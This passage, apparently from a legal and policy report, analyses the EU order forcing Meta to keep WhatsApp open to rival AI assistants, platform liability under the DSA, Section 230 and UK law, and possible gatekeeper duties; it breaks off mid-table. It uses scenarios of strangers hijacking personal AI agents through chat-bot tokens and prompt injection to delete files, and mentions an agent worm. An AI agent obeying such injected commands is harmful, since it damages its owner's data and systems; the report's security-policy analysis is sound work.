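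The European Commission's interim measures against Meta do not prejudge its final findings, according to its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), so Meta could still win the main case. The Commission can impose such measures if a company appears "at first sight" to have broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It has used this power only twice under the current rules, first against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

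Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that represents it. The appeal appears to be pending. Meta has at least one favorable precedent. The court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health in 2001, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

### What 300 messages would cost

Suppose someone asks an assistant ten questions a day and gets one message in reply to each. That makes 300 replies in a 30-day month, and under the March fee the provider would owe Meta:

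- 300 × €0.0490 = €14.70 in the cheapest country
- 300 × €0.1323 = €39.69 in the most expensive

A provider with 100,000 such users would owe between €1.47 million and €3.97 million a month, before paying for the computing that produces the answers. The fee alone would use up a €10 monthly subscription after 204 replies at the lowest rate or 75 at the highest. An assistant that splits a long answer into three messages would reach that point three times as fast.

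Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said that rivals could not sustain such a fee. Given the sums involved, this is plausible for free or cheap assistants, though a company that charges lawyers €200 a month could afford it. Even if Meta charged its own assistant, Meta AI, the same fee, the money would stay within the company.

The fee would also do little for security. The assistant's provider pays it each time the assistant answers, so a stranger can send the assistant many prompt injections without paying anything.

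### From newspaper deliveries to car dashboards

For most of the past three decades, a company in Meta's position would have had a strong defence. In the Bronner case of 1998, a newspaper wanted to use a delivery network that a dominant rival had built for its own papers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rival could be forced to share only under strict conditions, including that access was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The court wanted to protect the rival's property and its incentive to invest, according to Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025).

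ChatGPT would probably fail the Bronner test on WhatsApp, because people can reach it through its own app and website. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether that test applies.

The court narrowed that test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel, let drivers find and reserve charging stations. The Italian authority fined Google more than €102 million for refusing to make JuicePass work with Android Auto, even though the app clearly didn't need Android Auto to survive.

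In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the refusal could be an abuse anyway. Google had developed Android Auto for other companies to use, so sharing it did not undermine the business plan behind its investment. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if access would only make an app more attractive to consumers.

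Clifford Chance derives four conditions from the judgment:

1. The platform's owner is dominant.
2. It refuses access.
3. The refusal could exclude, obstruct or delay a product that competes, at least potentially, with one the owner supplies or could supply.
4. The refusal restricts competition on the merits and could therefore harm consumers.

*CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese et al., 2025) concluded that a dominant company would probably break the law if it gave third parties access to its platform and later hindered particular ones. Meta announced its ban five months later.

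The Commission applied the new rule to WhatsApp. It found that Meta had, at first sight, been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta had built the business interface for third parties and opened it to them, so access did not have to be indispensable. According to escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the Italian authority had also relied on Android Auto.

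This area of law is new. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp decision cited Android Auto. In older cases, such as one against Microsoft, a company's past supply to a rival was one factor within the strict test, whereas in the WhatsApp decision it helps determine which test applies. Steptoe nevertheless expects indispensability to decide the dispute, and if the General Court agrees, Meta's chances improve considerably.

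### Meta's case

According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta objected that the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, and called it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

Before the ban, Meta chose to charge nothing for assistants' replies, and Ribera said the Commission was only asking it to go back to what it had been doing until January. OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy, but the order also covers small providers like Luzia.

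Meta has a stronger argument about how long the free access could last. The Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company to ask for appropriate payment when it has to develop a new way to connect, so EU law doesn't treat every fee as an abuse. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero, and notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. Meta might have to provide free access for three years without learning what it may charge afterwards.

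Meta also denies that its rivals need WhatsApp. In Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*, a spokesperson listed app stores, websites, devices and industry partnerships as other ways to reach users. This would be a good answer under Bronner, but under Android Auto it is mostly relevant to how much harm the ban could do.

The Commission published its full decision on October 20. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the argument that access was unnecessary. It also rejected Meta's claims that "technical pressures" justified the exclusion and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

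The argument about technical pressures, meaning the load that assistants put on WhatsApp's systems, comes closest of these to a safety reason. An assistant can send far more messages than an airline's booking system. But Meta already caps how many messages a business number can handle per second, and it could have set a lower cap for heavy users. Load is a reason to limit traffic, but it is a poor reason to expel a whole category of company, including assistants with few users.

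The Commission reasoned that Meta could no longer argue that access would weaken its incentive to invest, because it had already decided to build the interface and let others in. This reasoning is fair for WhatsApp but less convincing for platforms that have not yet opened. A dominant company has a reason never to offer an interface if it knows it may be unable to close it again or charge for it. If companies withhold interfaces for this reason, more people who want a personal agent on their platforms would have to use unofficial clients.

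### Security as a reason to refuse

Under the Android Auto judgment, a dominant platform can still refuse access if it has no ready-made way to connect that type of app and creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity. According to Clifford Chance, the platform has the initial burden of proving this justification.

Google's conduct in that case shows why courts want proof. Google first told Enel that Android Auto supported only third-party media and messaging apps, and later cited security and a shortage of resources. A safety reason given only after a rival complains looks like an excuse, even when the risk is real.

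Meta would have trouble using this exception for a blanket ban. Luzia had already been using the existing connection for two and a half years when Meta changed its terms. Meta would have to explain what had become dangerous in October 2025 and why the danger didn't extend to Meta AI. None of the three arguments in MLex's summary is about malware, prompt injection or hijacked accounts, and Ribera said Meta had given no convincing justification for its changes. The case therefore offers little guidance on what would happen if a platform had good evidence of such a threat.

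It is also unclear which dangers can justify shutting out an AI assistant. The Android Auto judgment refers to the security of the platform. A worm that spreads between WhatsApp accounts threatens WhatsApp itself, so Meta could probably rely on that danger. If a stranger gets an agent to delete its owner's files, WhatsApp keeps working normally and only the owner's computer is harmed. Meta could argue that protecting its users is part of running a safe platform, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

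A dispute over Android concerns security more directly. In July 2026, the Commission set out how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes duties on the largest platforms. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* discusses that decision alongside the WhatsApp order. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* objects that outside apps would get powerful permissions on people's phones without the vetting that phone makers now do.

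Google's objection is stronger than any Meta could make about its business interface, because Android would grant the dangerous permissions, while WhatsApp only lets an assistant send and receive messages. Google also has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but it acknowledges that the Commission's decision provides for a flexible, evidence-based process that could change the measures if harms appear.

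### How a safety rule would differ from the ban

The Commission has ruled on only the first two measures in the table, and only provisionally. The other assessments are predictions based on the Android Auto conditions.

| Measure by a dominant platform | Who loses access | Likely position under Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on general-purpose assistants, except the platform's own | Every rival | An abuse at first sight |
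| Fee that rivals can't sustain | Most rivals in practice | The same as a ban, at first sight |
| Closing accounts that investigators have linked to malware | Individual offenders | Easy to defend |
| Message cap for every assistant, including the platform's own | Nobody, though heavy users have to wait | Probably lawful if the cap fits the load |
| Security audit that every provider must pay for | Small providers that can't afford it | Uncertain |
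| Ban on assistants that can run commands on a computer | Only rivals, if the platform's own assistant can't do this | Uncertain |

Closing malware accounts is easy to defend because the decision depends on what each account has done. A court could check the evidence, and an honest competitor would lose nothing. The last two measures are harder to judge because a rule can formally apply to everyone and still hurt only rivals.

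Suppose Meta barred every assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, and Meta AI had no such feature. The rule would apply to Meta AI too, but in practice it would only stop rivals from offering something Meta AI lacked. A court would probably want evidence that these assistants had caused harm through WhatsApp. It might also ask whether a milder rule would work, such as requiring the user to approve dangerous commands outside the chat. If Meta later gave Meta AI the same power and dropped the rule that week, the safety argument would look very weak.

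Audits raise a similar problem, because a €50,000 security test would be a minor expense for OpenAI but might keep a start-up off WhatsApp. Meta could reduce the problem by accepting tests from several independent firms and asking less of small providers, although a serious flaw at a small provider can still expose all its customers.

The June order complicates new safety rules for Meta in particular. It restores the terms from before October 15, 2025, so Meta can presumably still enforce its older limits and close abusive accounts. Even a sensible new condition would change those terms if it applied only to AI assistants. Meta would be wise to get the Commission's agreement before adding one, which could delay its response to a spreading attack.

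Article 102 applies only to dominant companies, so a smaller platform that isn't dominant could ban every AI agent without breaking it. The Commission's finding concerns WhatsApp and doesn't show that Telegram, Discord or Slack is dominant in any market.

### Agents on personal accounts

The order protects third-party general-purpose assistants that use WhatsApp's business interface. Meta can still ban a personal WhatsApp account that someone links to OpenClaw through an unofficial client, because the order does not cover that use.

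An owner who challenged such a ban would probably lose. OpenClaw may well compete with Meta AI, but WhatsApp built its linked-device system for its own apps and never invited other developers to use it, so the Android Auto rule would be unlikely to apply. The owner would then have to meet the Bronner test, which requires access to be indispensable. Access to WhatsApp is hardly indispensable for an agent that also works on Telegram, Discord and Slack.

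A determined owner could instead register a business number and connect their agent through the official interface. It is unclear whether the order would help them, because the Commission wrote it to protect competition between providers of AI assistants, and a person with one agent on one laptop is more a customer than a competitor in that market.

A company that sells computer-controlling agents has a better claim. Rabbit, for example, already lets users send instructions to its desktop agent through Telegram and iMessage. If Rabbit connected the agent to a WhatsApp business number and the agent counted as a general-purpose assistant, the order would appear to guarantee it free access in Europe.

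This would have security advantages over thousands of unofficial clients, because Meta can read messages sent to a business number and would know which company was responsible for the number. As with managed bots on Telegram, the disadvantage is that someone who broke into the company's servers might be able to send commands to every customer's computer at once.

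## What liability law already asks of platforms

Competition law limits which AI software a dominant platform may shut out, while liability law determines when a platform must act against a bot and whether it must pay for the damage the bot causes if it doesn't act.

Suppose a stranger adds their own Telegram bot to an accountant's agent, as Zenity Labs did in its demonstration, and orders the agent to delete the clients' files. Nobody had complained about the bot before then. The next day, an investigator finds the bot's token on the computer and reports it to Telegram. Telegram leaves the bot active, and a month later the stranger uses it to wreck a second computer.

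Under both EU and US law, Telegram probably owes the accountant no compensation. The second victim has a better chance of compensation in Europe, where a company that stores illegal material can lose its protection from liability if it ignores a good report. In the United States, a report usually has very little effect on the company's liability.

### Conduits, hosts and online platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers companies that carry or store other people's information for users in the EU, wherever they are based. Its requirements depend on what the service does with the information.

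A "mere conduit", a service that transmits users' content, isn't liable for what it carries as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or choose or change the content. It may store a message on the way, but only for as long as delivery reasonably requires.

A host stores information at a user's request. It is protected from liability as long as it doesn't know about illegal content or activity, or acts quickly once it finds out. An online platform is a host that also makes the information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. It has extra duties, such as running a complaints system.

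One company can fall into all three categories, because the DSA classifies each service separately. Signal, which only queues messages for offline devices, looks like a conduit. Telegram is harder to classify. It holds a bot's uncollected messages only briefly, as a conduit might, but it also stores the chat so people can reread it, which is closer to hosting. Slack and Discord also keep long message histories.

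Whether Telegram counts as a conduit or a host for this chat could decide the second victim's case. A conduit is protected regardless of what it knows, so Telegram would lose its protection by ignoring the investigator's report only if it were a host.

A private chat with a bot is very unlikely to make Telegram an online platform, because the sender decides who receives each message. The status of groups is less clear. Under the DSA's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a group counts as public only if people who want to join are admitted automatically. So a group with an open link is public, but one whose administrator approves each member is private, even if it has 50,000 members.

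Tona, Beckers and van de Geer (2025) call this the strict reading in *Group Chats, Public Platforms?*, a paper for the Dutch regulator. They find that a more flexible reading, which takes a group's actual reach and function into account, fits the law's aims better. Under that reading, a worm that spreads among agents in a large, semi-closed group could trigger the extra duties, including giving priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers". They warn that regulators in different countries may disagree.

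### Before anyone reports the bot

The DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty on these companies to monitor what they carry or look for illegal activity. An EU country therefore couldn't require Telegram to scan every bot's chats for malware. A court can still order monitoring in a specific case, for example to stop a known attacker from coming back.

General awareness of a problem doesn't count as knowledge either. Telegram learned from the FBI's alert about Iranian hackers that criminals used its bots, but the alert wouldn't have identified the bot on the accountant's computer.

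A company might worry that it would lose its liability protection by voluntarily looking for malware. Under the DSA, a good-faith search doesn't remove the protection by itself. But if Telegram finds a malicious bot, it knows about that bot and has to act, so a company that would rather not know still has some reason not to look.

From the start, hosts must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content, and both conduits and hosts must set out in clear language what they restrict and how they enforce it, including any use of algorithms. If Telegram wanted to close bots because they control computers, it would have to say so in its terms. Telegram reserves "sole discretion" in those terms, but in the EU it must apply its rules objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights.

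### What the investigator's report changes

A good report to a host identifies the bot, explains why it is illegal, gives the reporter's name and email address, and states that the reporter believes the claims are accurate. The host then counts as knowing about the bot if a diligent company could tell that the bot is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

"This bot runs commands on a computer" would fail that test, since an ordinary owner's agent does the same. The investigator could make a much stronger case with the token, the settings that the attack changed, a record of the deletion orders and a statement from the accountant that the bot wasn't theirs. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal because it relates to an illegal activity, so the deletion orders should count. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires EU countries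 to treat serious unauthorised deletion of someone's data as a crime.

Once the host knows about illegal content, the DSA requires it to act "expeditiously" but doesn't set a deadline in hours. Pastebin's average of one day in the study by Yao and colleagues would surely qualify, while Google's 138 days would be hard to defend.

The host also has to tell the investigator what it decided. If it closes a bot, it must usually give the owner its reasons, say whether it used automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. An owner whose bot had been taken over by a stranger might first learn of the attack from this notice. Only online platforms must offer an internal complaint process, with at least six months to complain and qualified staff to supervise the decision. If a host closes a private bot by mistake, the owner may therefore have to go to court.

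A host that ignores a good report loses its protection but doesn't automatically become liable. The second victim would still have to win under national law, perhaps by proving that Telegram was negligent and that closing the bot would have prevented the damage. Prevention could be difficult to prove if the stranger had already installed another remote-control program, as Zenity Labs did.

### Reports to police and orders from courts

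Under the DSA, a host that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Prighter's *Recital 56* reproduces the law's examples of such crimes, which come from EU laws on human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism. Deleting an accountant's files wouldn't normally qualify, but deleting a hospital's medication records might. The DSA contains no general duty to report malware to the police.

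Courts can order conduits and hosts to stop an infringement even when the company isn't liable for it. The power to issue these orders comes from other EU or national laws, while the DSA sets minimum standards for them. An order must identify the illegal content, explain why it is illegal and name the legal basis for the order. The company must tell the authority what it did and normally has to inform the user, though criminal investigators can sometimes delay that notice.

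Authorities can also order a company to identify a user, but under the DSA such an order covers only data the company has already collected for its service. The IP addresses Telegram keeps might help trace the stranger, but a service that keeps almost no records would have little to hand over.

### Who must disclose that an agent is an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed other parts of the Act but not this requirement, according to the law firm Cobalt. A separate rule on marking AI-generated content now also applies to providers of older systems, who had until December 2 to comply.

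The duty falls on whoever develops the agent, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that open-source systems are covered. A messaging company that only carries an outside agent's messages doesn't provide that agent, so Telegram doesn't have this duty for OpenClaw, while Meta does for Meta AI.

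Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. If an owner's agent emails a supplier about an invoice, the supplier should learn both facts from the first message. The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that the interaction is with an AI, but the European Commission would limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. The rule also doesn't cover exchanges between agents if their output isn't meant to reach a person. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

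This rule would hardly help Telegram find dangerous agents. It requires a disclosure that people can notice, so a machine-readable mark alone wouldn't satisfy it. Even if every provider complied, Telegram would learn little about whether a bot can run shell commands. A hijacked agent would also keep displaying the disclosure.

### Section 230 and what it leaves out

In the United States, platforms rely mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

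In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even after a service has been told about harmful content. An unknown person had posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for offensive T-shirts, and Zeran complained to AOL after receiving abusive calls. The court reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would have a reason to remove anything that anyone complained about.

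Telegram would make the same argument against the second victim. The stranger wrote the orders, and leaving an account open is the kind of decision publishers make. Many American courts would probably agree. The victim could reply that giving an agent an order is closer to operating a machine than to publishing. That distinction is fair, but Section 230 refers broadly to "information" and doesn't require an audience.

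Section 230 has limits. It doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or most intellectual property claims, and it doesn't cover material that the service creates itself. Some courts have also allowed claims about a company's own conduct:

- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because it concerned the app's design.
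- In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same court allowed a claim that a website for models had failed to warn users about two men it allegedly knew were using the site to find victims.

The second victim could adapt either argument, for example by claiming that Telegram should have offered safer settings for personal bots. A warning claim seems more promising if Telegram could see from its own records that another computer was polling with the reported token. Even if Section 230 didn't block the case, the victim would still have to show that Telegram owed them a duty of care, which is far from certain when they may never have had a Telegram account.

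Section 230 also protects services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable. In 2019, a court refused this protection to the security company Malwarebytes at an early stage of a lawsuit by a competitor that accused it of blocking rival software to harm competition. An American platform that blocked other companies' agents while promoting its own could face a similar accusation.

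### Aiding a wrongdoer through a general service

Even without Section 230, a victim who accused Telegram of helping the attacker would have to overcome *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In that case, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it.

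The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the companies had given the group the same services they gave everyone else. Failing to remove the group was not enough, since the relatives had identified no separate legal duty to do so. The court left room for liability where a company gives a wrongdoer unusual help, or support so extensive that a court could infer intent.

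Telegram gives the stranger the same bot API it gives millions of others. The second attack is a harder case than *Taamneh* because Telegram now knows about one particular bot from the investigator's report, but doing nothing would probably still not amount to participation. Telegram's legal position would be much weaker if it restored the bot after the attacker asked for help.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow approach in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, citing more than 163,000 notices of piracy by its customers. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees, and a jury awarded $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

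The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement, a form of liability for someone else's copyright violation, requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The decision was unanimous, though Justice Sotomayor wrote a concurrence that Justice Jackson joined, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026).

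If the same test applied to hacking, Telegram would probably pass it. People use its bot API for weather reports and customer service as well as for malware, which Telegram's rules forbid. A company that advertised bots for taking over other people's computers would fail the test.

But *Cox* is a copyright ruling, and a hacking victim would bring different claims. Negligence doesn't require intent, so the decision doesn't settle whether a platform was careless. Cox could stop a customer's piracy only by cutting off an internet connection that a whole household might use. Telegram can close one bot without affecting anyone else's account, so it has less excuse for ignoring a well-documented report.

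The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue the attacker. It excludes claims over negligent software design, so it offers little help against Telegram or OpenClaw's developers.

An official request or court order has more effect than a private report. US investigators can require a provider within their jurisdiction to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can obtain messages with a warrant. Courts have also authorised the government to seize domains used by botnets such as Coreflood. A private plaintiff may have more trouble. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to remove reviews, which was issued in a lawsuit where Yelp wasn't a defendant.

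### The French case against Pavel Durov

French authorities have gone further than a civil lawsuit by pursuing Telegram's founder personally. They arrested Pavel Durov in August 2024 and, days later, charged him with complicity in illegal activity on the app and set bail at €5 million (Fortune, *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with ‘complicity’ in illegal acts*, 2024). In France, such a charge opens a formal investigation, after which investigating judges decide whether to drop the case or send it to trial.

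Prosecutors allege that Telegram was complicit in crimes including drug sales and the distribution of child abuse images. They also accuse it of withholding material it was legally required to give investigators, according to Fortune (2024). The Paris prosecutor's list of charges includes complicity in supplying tools for breaking into computer systems. That charge is the closest to the accountant's case, although offering a hacking tool on Telegram differs from sending orders through a bot.

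Durov denies the allegations. In December 2024, he told the judges that he hadn't created Telegram for criminals but acknowledged that their presence was growing, and he promised stronger moderation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). He also initially blamed the French authorities for failing to alert Telegram to the alleged crimes, according to extracts described in eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. The dispute is therefore partly about notice, meaning what the authorities told Telegram and what it did in response.

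The judges relaxed Durov's travel restrictions in July 2025. According to AFP's sources in organised crime cases, Telegram was by then cooperating better with French judicial authorities. On July 8, 2026, the judges questioned him for a fourth time, for more than six hours. Petrov (2026), in *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции*, cites his lawyers as saying that nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence to support the accusations. The reports mention no trial or finding of guilt.

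The DSA could matter if the case reaches trial, since its protections apply to every type of liability. They don't apply to a company that deliberately works with users to commit crimes, but offering encryption or anonymity isn't enough to show that a company did so. They also wouldn't excuse a failure to obey a lawful demand for data, because that would be Telegram's own conduct.

### Bots in Britain's Online Safety Act

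Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a specific rule for content posted by bots. To decide whether the content is illegal, a service has to consider the conduct and state of mind of the person it can assume controls the bot. This works for a spammer's bot, but when a stranger hijacks someone's agent to do harm, it isn't obvious whether the service should assume the stranger or the innocent owner is in control.

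The Act covers messaging apps but exempts email and SMS. Services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. British law therefore requires more of services before anyone reports illegal content than the DSA requires of an ordinary host. But the Act concentrates on harmful content, so it is poorly suited to a private message that affects only a computer.

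### Duties before and after notice

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which a stranger used a messaging platform to operate someone else's agent. The table applies general rules to that situation, and its last column lists the main undecided points.

| Legal system | Before notice | After a specific report | After a valid court order | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the chat counts as hosting | Provide a way to report illegal content; publish rules and apply them fairly; no general monitoring | Act quickly or lose protection; explain the decision; report threats to life or safety | Stop the infringement or supply existing data, and tell the authority what was done | Whether a private chat with a bot counts as hosting; how quickly a platform must close a malicious bot |
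| EU, if Telegram is a mere conduit | Publish rules and apply them fairly; no general monitoring | No loss of protection for failing to act | The same as for a host | Whether storing chat history rules out this category |
| United States | No general duty to look for malicious bots | Usually no duty to close the bot | Preserve or supply data; obey valid orders, though Section 230 may block some private ones | Whether Section 230 covers orders that operate a computer; whether a platform must warn known victims |
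| United Kingdom | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Remove illegal content swiftly | Obey the order | Whose intent counts when a stranger controls an owner's agent |

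## Which duties platforms could reasonably carry

Current law mostly requires platforms to respond once someone reports a malicious bot. A legislature could require more, but a badly chosen duty would burden thousands of innocent bot owners while attackers moved elsewhere. Legal scholars have a well-known test for when an intermediary should be responsible for other people's misconduct.

### Kraakman's test

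Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise someone who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor gained most from it. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant does this by refusing to approve false accounts, and Telegram could do it by refusing a bot's token.

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to internet companies and listed Kraakman's four conditions:

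1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the costs to innocent third parties.

Attacks through chat bots meet the first condition fairly easily. The hackers in the FBI's alert worked for a foreign government, and ordinary criminals are often abroad too. Platforms already have some incentive to act, since malware harms their reputation. But the victim of a malware bot may not have a Telegram account, in which case Telegram doesn't lose a customer by responding slowly.

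The third condition is the hardest to meet because attackers can move to another channel. Telegram can reliably cut off malware that relies on a single bot, but it can't stop an attacker who is still choosing a channel from picking a different one. Duties that protect existing victims, or agents whose owners have already chosen a channel, are therefore more likely to meet this condition than duties meant to keep attackers off messaging platforms altogether.

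How much work detection takes depends partly on the gatekeeper's role. Kraakman distinguished three roles. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. Telegram acts as a bouncer when it closes a bot that an investigator has linked to malware. It would make a poor chaperone because it can't see what the bot does on the computer.

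A duty to report suspected wrongdoing looks milder than a duty to stop it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels under which gatekeepers would only have to report their suspicions, as under anti-money-laundering rules. Most such reports about bots could be false alarms, so a duty to report confirmed malware would be more useful.

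### Registered senders for text messages

A text message can display a sender name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number, and fraudsters use this to impersonate trusted organisations. Singapore set up a registry of sender names in March 2022, which was voluntary at first. Scams by text message fell 64% between late 2021 and mid-2022, according to *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, a notice from IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator.

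Registration became compulsory on January 31, 2023, and messages from unregistered names now carry the label "Likely-SCAM". IMDA reports a 70% fall in cases over the next three months. Nearly 4,000 merchants had registered by December, up from 198 in October 2022.

Fraud as a whole kept rising. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* reports 31,728 scams in 2022, 46,563 in 2023 and 51,501 in 2024. In 2024, cases in which the scammer made contact through a messaging platform rose by 2,777, more than twice the total of 1,285 cases that began with a text message, and cases on Telegram nearly doubled.

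According to The New Paper's *Don't fall prey*, the police said that criminals had "pivoted to other means" after registration began. The registry doesn't cover messaging apps. It seems to have made text messages safer but not to have reduced fraud overall, although fraud might have risen faster without it.

Singapore then placed duties on the apps themselves. A code that took effect in June 2024 required WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Facebook and Instagram to act quickly against malicious accounts, take reasonable steps to verify users and report to the authorities every year. Scam cases on designated services fell about 37% from 2024 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026).

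Over the same period, scams and cybercrime overall fell by almost a quarter (Singapore Police Force, *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025*, 2026). Cases on TikTok, which was not among the five services originally covered, rose 37.8%.

Singapore's experience is fairly good evidence that duties on platforms can reduce fraud, but the police also arrested scammers and froze bank accounts, so the effect of the duties is hard to isolate. By the first half of 2026, cases on designated services were falling no faster than scams in general (14.1% against 14.4%), according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

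The comparison with agents fails in one important way, because registration helps people recognise an impostor, while a hijacked agent uses a genuine account that its owner already recognises. A perfect registry would have listed the accountant's agent correctly but would not have stopped a stranger from giving the agent orders.

### Authentication for bulk email

Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its users to authenticate those messages, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Authentication lets Gmail check that a message comes from the domain it names. An earlier rule, which required some form of authentication from all senders, had cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

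Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's results for the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer that year. 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

These figures measure compliance better than they measure harm. A spammer can authenticate mail from a domain they own, so fraud may have fallen much less than unauthenticated mail did.

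Email also started from a weaker position than chat, because anyone can put a false sender's address on an email, whereas Telegram can already identify the account that sent each message. The rules gave Gmail a way to verify senders, which chat platforms already had.

The email rules are more useful as evidence that a large company can get outsiders to change their systems by refusing their traffic. Google introduced the penalties gradually and stepped up rejections only in November 2025, 21 months after the rules began. Even so, 36.9% of senders in a survey by the email company Mailgun weren't familiar with the rules, though many of these may have sent too little mail to be affected.

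### Quarantine for infected customers

Internet providers offer the best-measured precedent, because researchers compared randomly assigned responses to infections. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that attacks cameras, storage drives and other household equipment.

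The provider quarantined some customers, who could then reach only 41 approved domains, including banking and antivirus sites. Any other web page led to a notice with instructions for removing the infection. Customers could usually release themselves by explaining on a form what they had done. A second group received only an email, and a third received no notice for 14 days.

| Response | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
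|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with a notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email had no detectable effect. Only half of the interviewees who were sent it remembered receiving it, while all those interviewed from the quarantined group remembered the notice. Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their PC, which couldn't clean a camera, but most still got rid of the infection, often by disconnecting the device.

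Quarantine also caused problems. Across this trial and an earlier stage of the study, 22 of 137 quarantined customers said they couldn't work, and nearly half called the help desk. Some ran small businesses from home and lost money. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers would adopt quarantine voluntarily, because they have little incentive.

A chat platform shouldn't expect a 92% success rate. Mirai usually disappears when someone restarts the device, which helps explain why 74% of the infections went away without any notice to the customer. Restarting an agent infected with ClawWorm, by contrast, triggers the attacker's task. An internet provider also knows who its customer is and can cut off nearly all of that customer's traffic, whereas Telegram can cut off only its own service and may know nothing about the victim of someone else's bot except an internet address.

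### What each duty would involve

The table covers seven duties that a law could place on messaging platforms.

| Duty | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Likely evasion | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
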